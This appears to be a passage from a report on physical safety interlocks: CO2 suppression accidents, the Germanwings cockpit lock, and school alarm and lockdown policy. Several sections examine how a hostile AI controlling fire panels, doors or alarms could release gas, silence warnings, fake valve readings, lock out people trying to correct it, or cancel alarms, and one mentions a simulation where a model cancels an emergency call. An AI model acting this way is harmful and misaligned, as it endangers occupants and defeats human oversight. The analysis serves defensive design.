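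With the panel's built-in battery charger, current flowing back from the batteries kept the processor at 5 volts, which hid the defect. But local rules required 60 hours of backup power to keep the fire system working through a power cut. This required bigger batteries and an external charger, and the manufacturer's instructions were to cut a link on the circuit board when fitting one. Cutting the link stopped the backflow, so a power cut could set off the gas.

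The testers disconnected the power more than 1,000 times in vulnerable arrangements and got more than 30 releases, a rate of roughly 3 percent. They got none in over 600 tests with the built-in charger and good batteries. The contractor's later *Review of the Code Compliance, Design, and Installation* (1999) notes that the building's system had lost mains power ten times in the previous 16 months without incident. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even if each power loss had a 3 percent chance of releasing the gas, ten in a row would pass without a release about 74 percent of the time (0.97^10). The true chance may have varied from day to day, since heat made releases more frequent.

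Disabling the release in software made no detectable difference in the tests. The panel's manufacturer, Notifier, later told the Board that "Software disable is not lock-out." The setting kept the panel's program from sending a discharge command, but the random signals reached the release chip without one.

Although the contractor had an obvious interest in blaming the manufacturer, its account of the fault is convincing because testers reproduced the fault in separate laboratories and then on the building's own panel. They also put a panel through over 12,000 power cycles with electrical noise and got no false release, which is evidence against the surge theory. Notifier admitted that a power loss could briefly activate the outputs of a panel with the external charger.

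### The two missing warnings

The system should have given two warnings before any gas reached the room. One was an alarm 30 seconds before the panel opened the cylinders. The panel's software started the alarm and the 30-second countdown only after a valid signal, such as one from a heat detector. The faulty release bypassed that part of the program, so the countdown never began.

The other warning should have come from the pipework. Once the cylinders opened, the gas had to pass through a small tank with a narrow opening, which delayed it by about 25 seconds. The original 1971 design included pressure switches there that would have detected the gas and made the panel sound the alarm. Someone deleted them from the drawings, and nobody added them when the laboratory replaced the panel in 1997. The mechanical delay apparently worked on the day, but no alarm sounded, so the workers carried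 on opening breakers during those 25 seconds. The Board thought that a 25-second warning would presumably have let everyone escape unhurt.

EPA suggested that the required warnings probably protect people only in a planned discharge, though it called this point speculative. The Idaho discharge is consistent with this, since the alarm depended on the same panel that had malfunctioned.

### Whether the crew should have locked the gas out

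The Board considered a physical lockout the one step that could have prevented the whole accident. If the control heads had been off the cylinders, the panel's false signal would have released no gas. But the Board preferred a lockable valve in the pipe, because removing the heads doesn't guard against every way of starting a discharge. It faulted the crew's planners for relying on what the laboratory called an impairment. This was a maintenance measure for taking equipment out of service and was never meant to protect people.

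The contractor replied that no rule had required a lockout. It argued that the federal rule on isolating hazardous energy covers only the machine under repair, and the crew was working on breakers, not the gas system. It said the fire code required a lockout only when people "not familiar with the systems and their operation" were in the room, and this crew had discussed the gas at its briefing. The contractor also disputed that the code required the pressure switches.

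The argument about familiarity is hard to accept because, according to the Board, the workers had no training on the gas, described its alarm variously as a buzzer, a bell and a siren, and in some cases believed that the system couldn't go off under any circumstances. The argument about the federal rule may be legally stronger, but where the rule applies, it forbids using push buttons, selector switches and similar control circuits to isolate energy. It therefore distinguishes between telling a machine not to act and making it unable to act.

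### The vault in New York

The other death happened in a securities firm's vault, according to OSHA's 2001 bulletin *Total Flooding Carbon Dioxide (CO2) Fire Extinguishing System*.

An account administrator was working late in a part of the vault that opened only with a swipe card. At 7:10 p.m. security staff locked the vault. The guard, who had no card for that part, looked through a small window and apparently saw nobody. The administrator soon found the door locked and seems to have tried unsuccessfully to call for help on a phone in the vault. At about 7:35 the administrator pulled a manual fire alarm inside the vault. The alarm sounded, and carbon dioxide immediately filled the locked room. Firefighters couldn't get in until an employee of the firm opened the vault. They then recovered the administrator's body.

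An interlock let gas flow only if the vault door was shut. If the door was open when someone pulled the alarm, the bell rang but no gas flowed until the door closed. The employer explained that a person who found a fire was supposed to pull the alarm, walk out and shut the door behind them. The alarm was inside the vault so that nobody outside could release gas on people within. Both safety measures made sense as long as the person pulling the alarm could leave.

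The circuit was designed as if a closed door proved that the room was empty. A door sensor detects only whether the door is closed, which is evidence that the room is empty only if the last person out closes it. Here the guard closed it from outside. Looking through the window was a second check, but the guard could see only part of the vault. If the card reader kept a record of who had gone in and out, that record was better evidence than either. An AI controller that relied on the door sensor could make the same mistake even if it meant no harm.

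OSHA proposed that pulling the alarm should release gas only if the door was open at that moment and somebody closed it afterwards. If the door was already shut, the circuit should block the release.

| Situation | Original circuit | OSHA's proposed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pulls the alarm with the door open, leaves and shuts it | Gas flows after the door shuts | Gas flows after the door shuts |
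| Someone pulls the alarm behind a shut door | Gas flows at once | No gas |
| Someone pulls the alarm with the door open and shuts it on a colleague still inside | Gas flows after the door shuts | Gas flows after the door shuts |

The change would have saved the administrator. It uses the order of events, which is better evidence that the person who pulled the alarm has left, but it can't detect a colleague further inside. OSHA relied on other measures for that, including an intercom, a sign-in log, video or a guard's inspection, and a rule that staff clear every part of the vault before anyone sets off the gas or closes the door.

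The firm had also broken several existing rules. The entrance had no signs about the gas, the alarm had no label describing what it would do, and there was no warning period before the discharge. A label might have stopped the administrator, but a warning period alone would not have been enough, because the door was locked.

### How many people the gas has killed

The EPA searched worldwide for incidents in which carbon dioxide fire suppression systems had killed or injured people. It found 51 from 1975 to about 1999, with 72 deaths and 145 injuries, and another 11 from earlier years, with 47 deaths and 7 injuries.

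These figures are minimums for the period, because nobody had to report such incidents to EPA and records of deaths in fires rarely identify the gas as the cause. They don't cover later incidents. The search excluded discharges that hurt nobody, so the figures don't measure how dangerous a typical discharge is. Many discharges are evidently harmless, since one aluminium company alone had about 600 a year across all its carbon dioxide systems.

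Relatively few of the accidents happened during fires. The largest group happened while people were maintaining or testing the gas system or equipment near it. On one US Navy ship, a worker fixing an overhead light slipped and stepped on the valve that released the gas. EPA lists no attacks among the causes. It does list some intentional discharges, but people made those to fight fires, to test equipment, for training or because of false alarms.

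### What the fire code requires now

The US code for carbon dioxide fire suppression systems is NFPA 12, which the National Fire Protection Association writes and many authorities adopt as law. According to the insurer AXA XL, the code has banned new total flooding systems in normally occupied rooms since its 2005 edition, with exceptions that should be very rare. The current edition, NFPA's *Standard on Carbon Dioxide Extinguishing Systems* (2024), still has a section on restrictions for such rooms.

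Older systems in occupied rooms may stay, but they need a lockout valve, a pneumatic time delay and a pneumatic alarm, the last two driven by the pressure of the gas. The code gave owners until the end of 2008 to fit all three, according to ORR Protection's *Fire Suppression Bulletin* (2019). The code's 2005 text, as quoted by the equipment maker TOMCO2 Systems (2006), also requires the delay and the alarm for total flooding of rooms that people only sometimes enter.

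Together these devices address what went wrong in Idaho. A worker can close the valve by hand, which keeps the gas out of the room whatever the panel does. If the valve is open and the cylinders release, the gas itself powers a horn or siren, so the warning no longer depends on the panel detecting the discharge. The gas must then pass through the delay before it can enter the room.

### Which safeguards would hold against a hostile panel

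The code is meant to prevent accidents. A hostile intruder or AI that controlled the panel could order a discharge without needing a hidden defect. It could also skip the 30-second countdown, keep the electric alarms silent, and re-enable the release if someone had disabled it in software. The pressure switches missing in Idaho wouldn't protect people either, because they report to the panel, which has to sound the alarm.

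The pneumatic alarm and delay would still work if an AI controlled the panel. Gas has to flow through the pipes to fill the room, and no command can stop it from sounding the horn or shorten the delay. But the delay only gives people time to leave, so it depends on exits that the AI can't keep locked. People also have to recognise the alarm and believe it. The AI could wear down their trust with false alarms, though it would have to use up gas to sound the pneumatic one.

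Of the three devices, only the lockout valve prevents a discharge altogether. It must be hand-operated, because the panel could open a motorised valve. NFPA (2019) requires the system to monitor the valve's position and signal when it changes, which helps guard against someone forgetting to reopen it. Workers also need to look at the valve itself, because a panel controlled by a hostile AI could display a false position. Even with the valve closed, some gas may escape from the horn during maintenance. On a forum for engineers, nucleareng78, in *nfpa 12 interpretation for co2 supression*, describes systems in which the valve closes the main pipe but not the line to the horn.

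The valve is less useful to people who work in the room every day, because it normally stays open so that the gas can reach a fire. When it is open, only the alarm and the delay protect them. The ban on new systems in occupied rooms protects them more than any device does.

The vault's door interlock would be a poor defence, because it allowed gas to flow when the door was shut, and an AI that controlled the door could shut it. OSHA's circuit wouldn't necessarily help, because it restricts only the manual alarm. To restrict the panel as well, designers would have to wire the interlock into the release line itself. Even then, gas could be released with people inside if the door was shut.

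People who no longer trust a controller may well cut its power, but this can release the gas, as it did when the crew cut the panel's power in Idaho. A panel without the Idaho panel's defect would have kept running on its backup batteries for up to 60 hours. Anyone shutting down a suspect panel should therefore close the lockout valve or take the control heads off first.

None of these devices helps if an AI controlling the panel withholds the gas during a real fire. The Idaho cylinders had levers that let anyone who could reach the shed release the gas without a signal from the panel, but a person there couldn't see whether the room next door was empty.

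Rules for ships go further in limiting automatic release by the control panel. When EPA wrote its report, the international convention on safety at sea prohibited automatic release of fire-extinguishing gas, except in systems aimed at a single piece of equipment. The US Coast Guard required a person to operate two separate manual controls, with limited exceptions for small systems. If those controls are mechanical, hostile software cannot release the gas by sending a command. The drawback is that a fire keeps burning until someone reaches the controls and decides that everyone is out.

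## The locked cockpit door of Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door lock worked as designed, protecting whoever was at the controls from anyone trying to get in. No AI was involved, but the case is relevant because the lock was designed on the assumption that the person at the controls could be trusted, and he was the person the others on board needed protection from.

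### Whom the door was meant to keep out

Regulators required stronger cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of France's civil aviation accident investigators, the US transport secretary formed a team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants. The team knew that a stronger door could cause safety problems, but judged these small compared with the danger of another intruder. In 2002 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered the operators of more than 6,000 aircraft to install reinforced doors, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2015), an insurance news site. International rules now require large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock and unlock from their station.

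The rules allowed for some trouble inside the cockpit, such as unconscious pilots, a sudden loss of air pressure or a broken lock, but not for a hostile pilot. In 2015 a task force set up by the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, found in its report, *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525*, that neither the original rules nor the later revisions had fully accounted for a threat from inside.

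The possibility was known in 2001, but regulators considered terrorism the greater threat. BEA lists a 1994 crash that a Moroccan captain caused deliberately, killing 44 people, and a 1999 EgyptAir flight on which a co-pilot, for reasons nobody could establish, kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing 217.

### How the lock settles a dispute

BEA published a description of how the cockpit door lock worked on the Germanwings aircraft, an Airbus A320. Three electric strikes lock the door as soon as it closes. The cabin side has a keypad, and the pilots have a switch with three positions (UNLOCK, NORM and LOCK) that springs back to NORM when released. Cameras show the pilots who is outside.

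Entering the normal code only sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The door stays locked unless a pilot holds the switch at UNLOCK.

The emergency code is for cases where the pilots may be unconscious. It sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody touches the switch in that time, the door unlocks for five seconds.

A pilot who is awake can reject either request by moving the switch to LOCK, which also disables the keypad for five minutes. The pilot can do this before anyone enters a code, and each new selection of LOCK starts another five minutes.

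| Person in the cabin | Person in the cockpit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the normal code | Does nothing | The door stays locked |
| Enters the emergency code | Does nothing for 15 seconds | The door unlocks for five seconds |
| Enters either code | Selects UNLOCK | The door unlocks |
| Enters either code | Selects LOCK | The door stays locked and the keypad stops working for five minutes |
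| Tries the keypad after a pilot has selected LOCK | Selects LOCK again every few minutes | The keypad never works |

The person inside the cockpit therefore decides whether the door opens. The emergency code is a safeguard against an incapacitated pilot, but a conscious pilot can cancel it with one movement of the hand. The system was designed this way because a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal the code.

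If the locking system loses power, the door unlocks but remains closed, so the lock is fail-safe. This helps people in the cabin only if they can cut the power. Many aircraft also have a manual bolt in case the electric lock fails. EASA's task force estimated that crews use the bolt on about one flight in 250,000, and found that nobody had fully assessed how a pilot might misuse it.

The same priority has also protected passengers. On a JetBlue flight in 2012, the captain became incoherent and walked out of the cockpit. The first officer then let in an off-duty captain. When the sick captain tried to get back in with his code, the door stayed shut, which EASA's task force credits to the manual bolt. Passengers held him down until the aircraft landed. A lock that always opened for the captain's code might have let him back to the controls.

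### From the captain's exit to the impact

Flight 9525 took off from Barcelona for Düsseldorf at 10:00 local time and levelled off at 38,000 feet. The captain left the cockpit at 10:30:24. The table lists the events that followed, based on BEA's analysis of the flight recorders.

| Minutes and seconds after the captain left | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:29 | The co-pilot sets the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, and the aircraft starts to descend |
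| 3:23 | An air traffic controller asks about the flight's altitude and gets no answer |
| 4:07 | The door buzzer sounds for one second |
| 4:40 | The first of four calls from the cabin interphone |
| 5:08 | The first of six series of sounds like knocking on the door |
| 6:49 | A muffled voice asks for the door to be opened |
| 9:06 | The first of five sounds like violent blows on the door |
| 10:17 | An automatic warning of approaching terrain begins |
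| 10:42 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

BEA concluded that the co-pilot kept the door locked on purpose, but it could not tell from the recordings how he used the switch. Investigators flew a similar aircraft to record the sounds of its controls and found that the switch made no consistent noise. The single buzz most probably came from the normal code. BEA considered it extremely unlikely that someone had entered the emergency code and the co-pilot had cancelled it in under a second. No further buzz followed, perhaps because the keypad was disabled or because the captain had stopped using it. The claim that the person inside can always keep others out therefore rests on the lock's design and BEA's tests rather than on a recorded struggle over the codes.

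People on the ground could see the descent but couldn't stop it. The control centre in Marseille called the aircraft eleven times, and French air defence called three times. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot had repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet, which BEA suggests may have been a rehearsal. The setting had no effect because the aircraft was already descending in a mode that didn't use it. It was a possible warning, and the aircraft transmitted it by radar, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

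A similar crash had killed 33 people in November 2013. The co-pilot of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight went to the toilet, leaving the captain alone in the cockpit. The selected altitude was then changed three times from inside the cockpit, which sent the aircraft towards the ground. The recorder picked up repeated knocking and calls from outside the cockpit.

In both crashes, the lock kept out a pilot who might have taken back the controls, but it did not itself bring the aircraft down. The Germanwings co-pilot made no demands. He had the means to coerce everyone on board but used them only to kill.

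### Other ways to design the door

After the crash, the German transport minister and the airlines set up a task force under the German Aviation Association (BDL). Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, chaired its group on cockpit doors, which also included other airlines, Airbus, government bodies and the unions of pilots and flight attendants. BDL's *Task Force on Airline Safety* (2015) lists nine alternatives but doesn't state the danger of each. The effects and dangers in this table are inferences from how the options would work.

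| Option | Likely effect on flight 9525 | New danger or cost |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker door without a manual bolt | People in the cabin might have broken in | Attackers might too |
| Biometric identification, with no bolt or deny function | The captain could have entered without consent | Attackers could force a pilot to use the reader, and a disturbed pilot could return |
| A temporary code for pilots, with no bolt | The captain could have entered if the co-pilot couldn't cancel the code | Attackers could force a pilot to reveal it |
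| A superior access code for pilots and cabin crew, with no bolt | The captain or a flight attendant could have opened the door | Attackers would have more people to threaten |
| Remote unlocking from the ground | Ground staff could have let the captain in | A hacker or a deceived official could open the door to attackers |
| An extra switch that locks the door permanently | None | Nobody could reach a pilot who used it and then lost consciousness |
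| Two reinforced doors with a space between them | None, if the co-pilot could still lock the inner door | Rescuers might have two barriers to get through |
| A toilet inside the protected area | The captain would have had no need to leave for the toilet | Passengers might lose a toilet, and pilots may still leave for other reasons |
| A clear area in front of the door whenever it opens | None | Crew must leave other duties to guard it |

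Most of the options that would have let the captain in could also let in a hijacker who forced a captain to open the door. A lock can check a code or a fingerprint, but not whether the person using it is acting freely.

Remote unlocking avoids this by giving the decision to someone whom attackers on board can't reach. But that person has to know what is happening on the plane. Flight 9525 crashed 7 minutes and 19 seconds after the controller's first unanswered question. In that time, ground staff would have had to rule out a broken radio and a hijacking. If the pilots were silent because they were fighting off intruders, unlocking the door could let the intruders in and cause a disaster.

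One of the group's criteria was that the final decision on opening the door remain in the cockpit, as international law already required. This largely determined the outcome in advance, because it ruled out any design that let the captain in against the co-pilot's will. The group recommended no short-term change to the lock, but suggested that manufacturers consider double doors and protected toilets for new aircraft.

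### Why the investigators left the door alone

BEA considered fingerprint access, a key that a pilot leaving the cockpit would carry, and moving the reinforced door back so that the toilet would be on the cockpit side. It concluded that each would either weaken security or cost money with little or no security benefit. BEA wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," and it recommended no change because it still regarded attacks from the cabin as the greater threat.

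That is a little too sweeping. Moving the toilet wouldn't make the door easier for an attacker to open, and it would keep both pilots on the same side of the door more often. The better argument against moving it is that a pilot who gets back into the cockpit may still be unable to save the aircraft. The EgyptAir captain got back to his seat and begged his co-pilot to pull up with him, but the aircraft still crashed.

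It is also hard to test whether the outside threat is greater. The German group's assessment was qualitative, and it based its assumption partly on the number of similar cases in civil aviation. But if few attackers have tried to enter cockpits since 2001, the doors may have deterred them, so a low count can't show how many would try a weaker door.

BEA instead concentrated on whether the person in the cockpit could be trusted. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and referred him for hospital treatment, but neither his employer nor any authority knew. BEA's eleven recommendations cover subjects such as psychiatric follow-up, medical confidentiality, support from other pilots and the financial cost of losing a licence.

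BEA also questioned how aviation medicine calculates risk. The usual limit is a 1 percent chance that a pilot will become incapacitated, on the assumption that the other pilot can take over. That assumption holds for a heart attack, but a second pilot offers much less protection against a colleague who wants to crash. BEA suggested that the limit for mental disorders that could lead to such an act should be at least 100 times lower, or 0.01 percent, but admitted that this might be hard to achieve.

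### The rule requiring two people in the cockpit

Regulators could also change who was in the cockpit when one pilot left. Some airlines already sent in a flight attendant. They had started doing so after September 2001 so that someone could check the area outside the door while the remaining pilot stayed seated. Some continued after cameras made the check unnecessary.

Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit or take equivalent measures. A flight attendant in the cockpit could let the captain back in, and the BEA thought another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking. But it noted that deliberate crashes had happened with two pilots present, and that the rule lets one more person into the protected area.

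In *Airborne Security*, a proposal on cockpit door controls, Ironside (2015) objected that cabin crew wouldn't recognise what a pilot was doing and probably couldn't prevent it. This objection applies more to a sudden dive than to a ten-minute descent with the captain knocking on the door. EASA's task force knew of no incident caused by cabin crew in the cockpit and wanted to keep the two-person cockpit rule. The German task force also found that the rule increased safety, although the pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested that it could be abolished.

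In July 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide, after assessing the risks, whether to require a second person in the cockpit. Australia's regulator took the same approach, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Lufthansa, which had required a second person, later changed its procedure.

In February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot became incapacitated while alone in the cockpit, and the aircraft flew on autopilot unsupervised for about ten minutes. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Madrid on Feb 17th 2024, first officer incapacitated* reports that the captain entered the emergency code and the co-pilot opened the door by hand before the 15-second delay ended. AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) reports that Spanish investigators concluded the incident showed the benefit of having a second authorised person in the cockpit. The emergency code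 is meant for cases like this, in which the pilot inside is incapacitated and isn't trying to keep anyone out.

On 18 May 2026 EASA restored its recommendation, in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), that at least two authorised people be in the cockpit throughout a flight, one of them a pilot at the controls. The second may be a flight attendant with more than a year's experience at the airline, and their duties include operating the door. The recommendation isn't mandatory, and it exempts flights with fewer than two cabin crew and aircraft with no spare cockpit seat. National authorities may also accept other measures that are equally safe. EASA says that the United States, China and Japan have mandatory policies.

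EASA says it aims to deal with a pilot who becomes incapacitated while alone, although it cites the Germanwings and Mozambican crashes among its reasons. Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly with the help of automation for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). The pilot flying would then routinely be alone in the cockpit unless someone else joined them.

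### If an AI had the final say over a lock

When several parties can control a lock, its designers must decide whose command takes priority. On the A320, the cockpit switch overrides the emergency code, which overrides the normal code. An AI that controlled the doors of a server room or a plant's control room could have the same priority as that switch. If it became hostile, it could lock out the people who came to correct it.

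Letting people overrule the AI would solve that problem but create another, because an intruder with stolen credentials could then overrule an AI that was rightly keeping them out. The same conflict arises when engineers protect an AI system against hackers, since measures that make it harder for outsiders to interfere with the system may also make it harder for its legitimate operators to stop it.

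The 15-second wait would be even less useful against an AI than against a pilot. It can reveal that a controller has crashed, but a working AI could reject every request immediately and keep renewing the five-minute lock for as long as it had power. Safeguards that take over when a controller stops responding don't protect people from one that issues hostile commands.

The parallel is limited, because the co-pilot was behind an armoured door in an aircraft that nobody could leave, and he needed to keep the door locked for less than eleven minutes. In a building, people may be able to cut the power to a fail-safe lock, use a mechanical release or get help from outside. The co-pilot also had no reason to bargain, because he planned to die. An AI might want to remain in control and so could have a reason to bargain, but this case offers no evidence on whether bargaining would work.

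The equivalent of a second person in the cockpit would be someone who can open the door without the AI's consent. A second copy of the same model would be a poor choice because it might have the same fault as the first. A human would be more independent, but Ironside's objection would still apply if that person couldn't tell what the AI was doing.

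## School fire alarms, evacuations and lockdowns

A fire alarm can empty a school without physical force, because pupils and staff have practised leaving when they hear it. The Germanwings co-pilot, by contrast, needed an armoured door to keep the captain out. Many schools also practise lockdowns, in which everyone stays out of sight in a locked room. Following the wrong drill is dangerous, because smoke can trap a class that stays in its room during a fire, and a class that goes into the corridor during a shooting may meet the gunman.

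Fire alarms brought pupils out of their classrooms in two US school shootings, once on purpose and once by accident. No AI was involved in either case.

### Westside and Parkland

On 24 March 1998, a pupil at Westside Middle School in Arkansas set off the fire alarm to bring people outside, where he and another boy shot at them. The boys were 11 and 13. Four pupils and a teacher died, and ten other people were wounded.

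On 14 February 2018, a former student killed 14 students and three staff members at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, and wounded 17 other people. The Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Commission's *Initial Report* (2019) found that the shooting set off the fire alarm across the campus when muzzle flash, gun smoke or dust from the ceiling interrupted a hallway detector's beam of light. Nobody had pulled an alarm. The commission writes in one place that the alarm sounded within seconds, but its timeline puts it 61 seconds after the first shots. The alarm stopped 18 seconds later.

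About 800 people were in the three-storey building. Whether teachers kept their classes inside or evacuated depended largely on whether they heard gunfire or the alarm first. People on the second floor hid, and the shots fired into classrooms there hit nobody. On the third floor, well over 100 students came out into the hallway, many of them smiling and chatting as if it were a drill. Some who turned back couldn't get into a classroom because its door had locked automatically behind them. Six people died on that floor, and the other 11 victims died on the ground floor, where the shooting began.

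The commission found that the alarm had caused confusion, but it put more weight on the lack of a prompt lockdown order (a "Code Red" at the school). The first Code Red that investigators could verify came over the staff radio 3 minutes and 16 seconds after the first shots. The public address announcement came only after the gunman had shot his last victim. The school had no written lockdown policy and had held no Code Red drill in the previous year.

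People on the second floor were closer to the gunfire and had better warning, so comparing the two floors doesn't isolate the alarm's effect. Still, people on the third floor had little reason other than the alarm to leave their classrooms.

Evacuation was also hard to reverse. One assistant principal said more than a thousand students were already at her assigned post outside when she heard the Code Red. She couldn't get them all back in, so she directed them away from the campus.

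Gun smoke set off the alarm again during the 2023 shooting at the Covenant School in Nashville. The resulting confusion led to a third grader's death, according to Mattise (2024), *Tennessee bill addressing fire alarms after Nashville school shooting heads to governor*. WPLN's *Fire or active shooter* reports that emergency calls show at least one teacher stepped into the hallway thinking the alarm might be a fire drill.

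### Checking an alarm before evacuating

Several US states now let schools look for the cause of an alarm before everyone leaves. The Minnesota State Fire Marshal's *Delayed and staged evacuations for schools* describes a method called positive alarm sequencing:

1. A detector signals the fire panel, but the horns and strobes stay off.
2. Trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal. If nobody does, the evacuation alarm sounds throughout the building.
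3. Once they acknowledge it, staff have up to 180 seconds to investigate. The state may allow another 60 seconds in a non-combustible building with sprinklers throughout.
4. Staff may reset the panel if the cause is harmless or if they find that the school needs a lockdown. Otherwise the alarm sounds when the time runs out.

Pulling a manual alarm ends the wait immediately, as does a second detector going off in a building without full sprinklers. Schools need state approval, and they qualify only if they have sprinklers throughout or smoke detection in every corridor, with a panel that shows where the signal came from.

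At Parkland, the shooting on the third floor began 1 minute and 53 seconds after the alarm. A three-minute wait before the alarm sounded might have kept the students on that floor in their classrooms until the gunman had shot his last victim, if staff had acknowledged the signal in time and no second detector had cut the wait short.

The method does not protect against someone who pulls a manual alarm on purpose. The Colorado Division of Fire Prevention and Control has suggested that many schools could remove most of their manual alarms for this reason. But a person who finds a real fire during the waiting period needs a manual alarm to warn everybody else.

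Other states divide the decision differently. Indiana's legislature ordered guidance on the subject in 2018, and the Indiana State Fire Marshal's *Guidance to Schools for Unplanned Fire Alarms* warns that attackers have used alarms to lure people into the open. Schools with delayed alarms may stay secured for up to three minutes, according to State Fire Marshal Joel Thacker. They must then evacuate unless someone has verified that an active shooter is on the property.

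The Illinois Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Life Safety and Security Options Related to Fire Alarm Activation* (2018) describes an option in which the alarm sounds as normal but classes wait about three minutes while staff look for smoke and check the exits for signs of an attack. Teachers have more information than under Minnesota's method, since they at least know that a detector has gone off and can leave early if they smell smoke.

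In response to the Covenant shooting, Tennessee passed *HB1644* in 2024. The law requires schools to consult the local fire department and police and develop a procedure for finding the cause of an alarm, including the possibility of a shooter. The procedure must comply with the fire and building codes.

Under the Indiana and Minnesota rules, a confirmed attack takes priority over an unconfirmed fire alarm. The rules help less when a fire and an attack are both real. Colorado's fire officials acknowledge they can't foresee every combination and tell staff to use their best judgment.

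Voice messages can make clear which emergency people face. In Minnesota, a school that wants to move pupils to another fire-resistant area instead of sending them outside must have a public address system that people can hear throughout the building. Its plan must also let staff silence the alarm briefly so that people can hear an order to evacuate. Because loudspeakers can carry specific instructions, they are more useful than a horn, but a hostile AI that controlled them could also do more harm by announcing a false reason to stay or a false route out.

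An AI could also exploit the waiting period. If it were responsible for acknowledging signals, it could accept each one within 15 seconds and reset the panel as though the cause were harmless, so no alarm would sound in the classrooms. Similarly, in Anthropic's simulation, a model could cancel an emergency call by treating it as a false alarm. Minnesota has trained staff acknowledge the signals. Its manual alarms are a further safeguard, but only if they can sound the horns without going through the AI.

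### The dispute between fire and security officials

Massachusetts officials oppose changing how schools respond to fire alarms. In a memo to fire chiefs and school superintendents, the state's fire marshal and education commissioner acknowledge that an intruder could use a fire alarm to harm people (Davine and Martinez, 2025). But they argue that waiting to evacuate could be deadly if a fire grows quickly, and that alarms should stay because they have saved many lives. They want staff and students to know that any alarm could mean a catastrophe.

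Supporters of a delay can answer that sprinklers slow a fire and that the wait has a strict limit. This is a good answer for a school that meets Minnesota's conditions, but a poor one for an old building with few detectors, where three minutes may be most of the time people have to get out.

Fire officials also have a legal objection. The fire code quoted by the South Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal (2018) forbids anyone to order a delay in reporting a fire to the fire department. A school could comply by calling the fire department while its classes wait. But Minnesota's method also seems to delay the signal sent outside the school, which is presumably lawful only if a detector's signal doesn't yet count as a fire.

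The security argument is that people evacuate automatically when a fire alarm sounds. William Lamberth, the Tennessee legislator who sponsored an earlier bill on the subject, told WPLN that children line up and leave because "that's what they're trained on." The State of Tennessee's *Fire Alarm Delayed Evacuation Response Guidance* warns that smoke from gunfire can therefore bring people together in unsafe places by setting off an alarm. This can happen without the attacker planning it, as it did at Parkland.

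As a partial answer, Davine and Martinez want staff to enter the hallway before their pupils, look for smoke, fire or an intruder, and then decide whether to leave, take another route or stay. This allows a quick check without a formal delay, but it exposes the teacher to any danger there and works only if the danger is visible. A teacher who looked out on the third floor at Parkland would at first have seen other classes leaving calmly.

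Attacks of this kind are rare. The Parkland commission counted 46 planned attacks on US schools between 1998 and 2018, and nobody died in 25 of them. Lockdowns are far more common. *School Lockdowns Are Common* (Walsh, 2026) covers a study which found that one in five students had been through a lockdown by middle school. The rarity of attacks is a reason to keep evacuation as the default. A short check before evacuating seems justified where the building can hold back a fire for that long, and hard to justify elsewhere.

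### Why nobody connects the two systems

Even a school with a sensible plan may have equipment that doesn't follow it. *Why Fire Alarm and Lockdown Systems Remain Disconnected in K-12 Schools*, published by SecurityInfoWatch in August 2026, attributes this to the way schools buy their equipment. Sibtain Naqvi, who wrote the article, found that every school project he had reviewed used separate contracts for the fire alarm, the security system and the door hardware. Each contractor tests its own part and signs its own form, so nobody has to test what a door does when a fire alarm and a lockdown happen together.

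The rules also treat panic alarms and door locks separately. More than a dozen states have passed a version of Alyssa's Law, which requires silent panic alarms that alert the police. These laws generally don't cover door hardware, and the main US life safety code, NFPA 101, doesn't cover panic alarms. A school can therefore pass every inspection and still have a lock that releases if the fire alarm goes off during a lockdown. Some installers discovered such a conflict only because a facilities director happened to ask.

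Naqvi recommends that designers write down what each door should do when both signals arrive, that the contractors test this together, and that one named person be responsible for the result. He estimates the joint test would take an extra hour. He works for a company that makes safety equipment, though his remedy doesn't require schools to buy a new product. His evidence comes from his own projects and from conversations in the trade, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

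Another solution would be to run both alarms from one system. Lockdown and evacuation alarms are usually separate in Britain too, according to the Fire Industry Association's guidance, *Use of fire alarm system for lockdown specifically in schools*. But customers have begun to ask for a single system, usually because they expect it to cost less.

A single controller could stop the two signals from contradicting each other. An AI might do this well, since it could compare smoke readings, camera images and panic alarms within seconds. But it could also send people out or keep them in as it chose, with no second system to contradict it. Naqvi's approach gives schools most of the benefit without that risk. The systems can stay separate as long as somebody decides in advance which signal takes priority at each door and tests the arrangement.

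### An AI model that chooses the way out

Researchers are already developing AI that would tell people where to go in a fire. *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires*, an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in June 2026, describes a model called Safe Step. It could control electronic exit signs that mark an exit as safe or point to another one.

Older methods look for the shortest safe path under current conditions. Safe Step also takes account of how the fire will grow while a person is walking. It compares routes by their fractional effective dose, a measure of how much toxic gas a person breathes in along the way. For a single gas, the usual definition is

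FED = (1/D) ∫ C(t) dt

where C(t) is the concentration around the person at time t, and D is the dose expected to incapacitate someone. A longer route can have the lower total. Suppose the near exit takes 20 seconds through smoke that adds 0.02 to the total every second, and the far exit takes 60 seconds through thin smoke that adds 0.002. The near route comes to 0.4 and the far one to 0.12.

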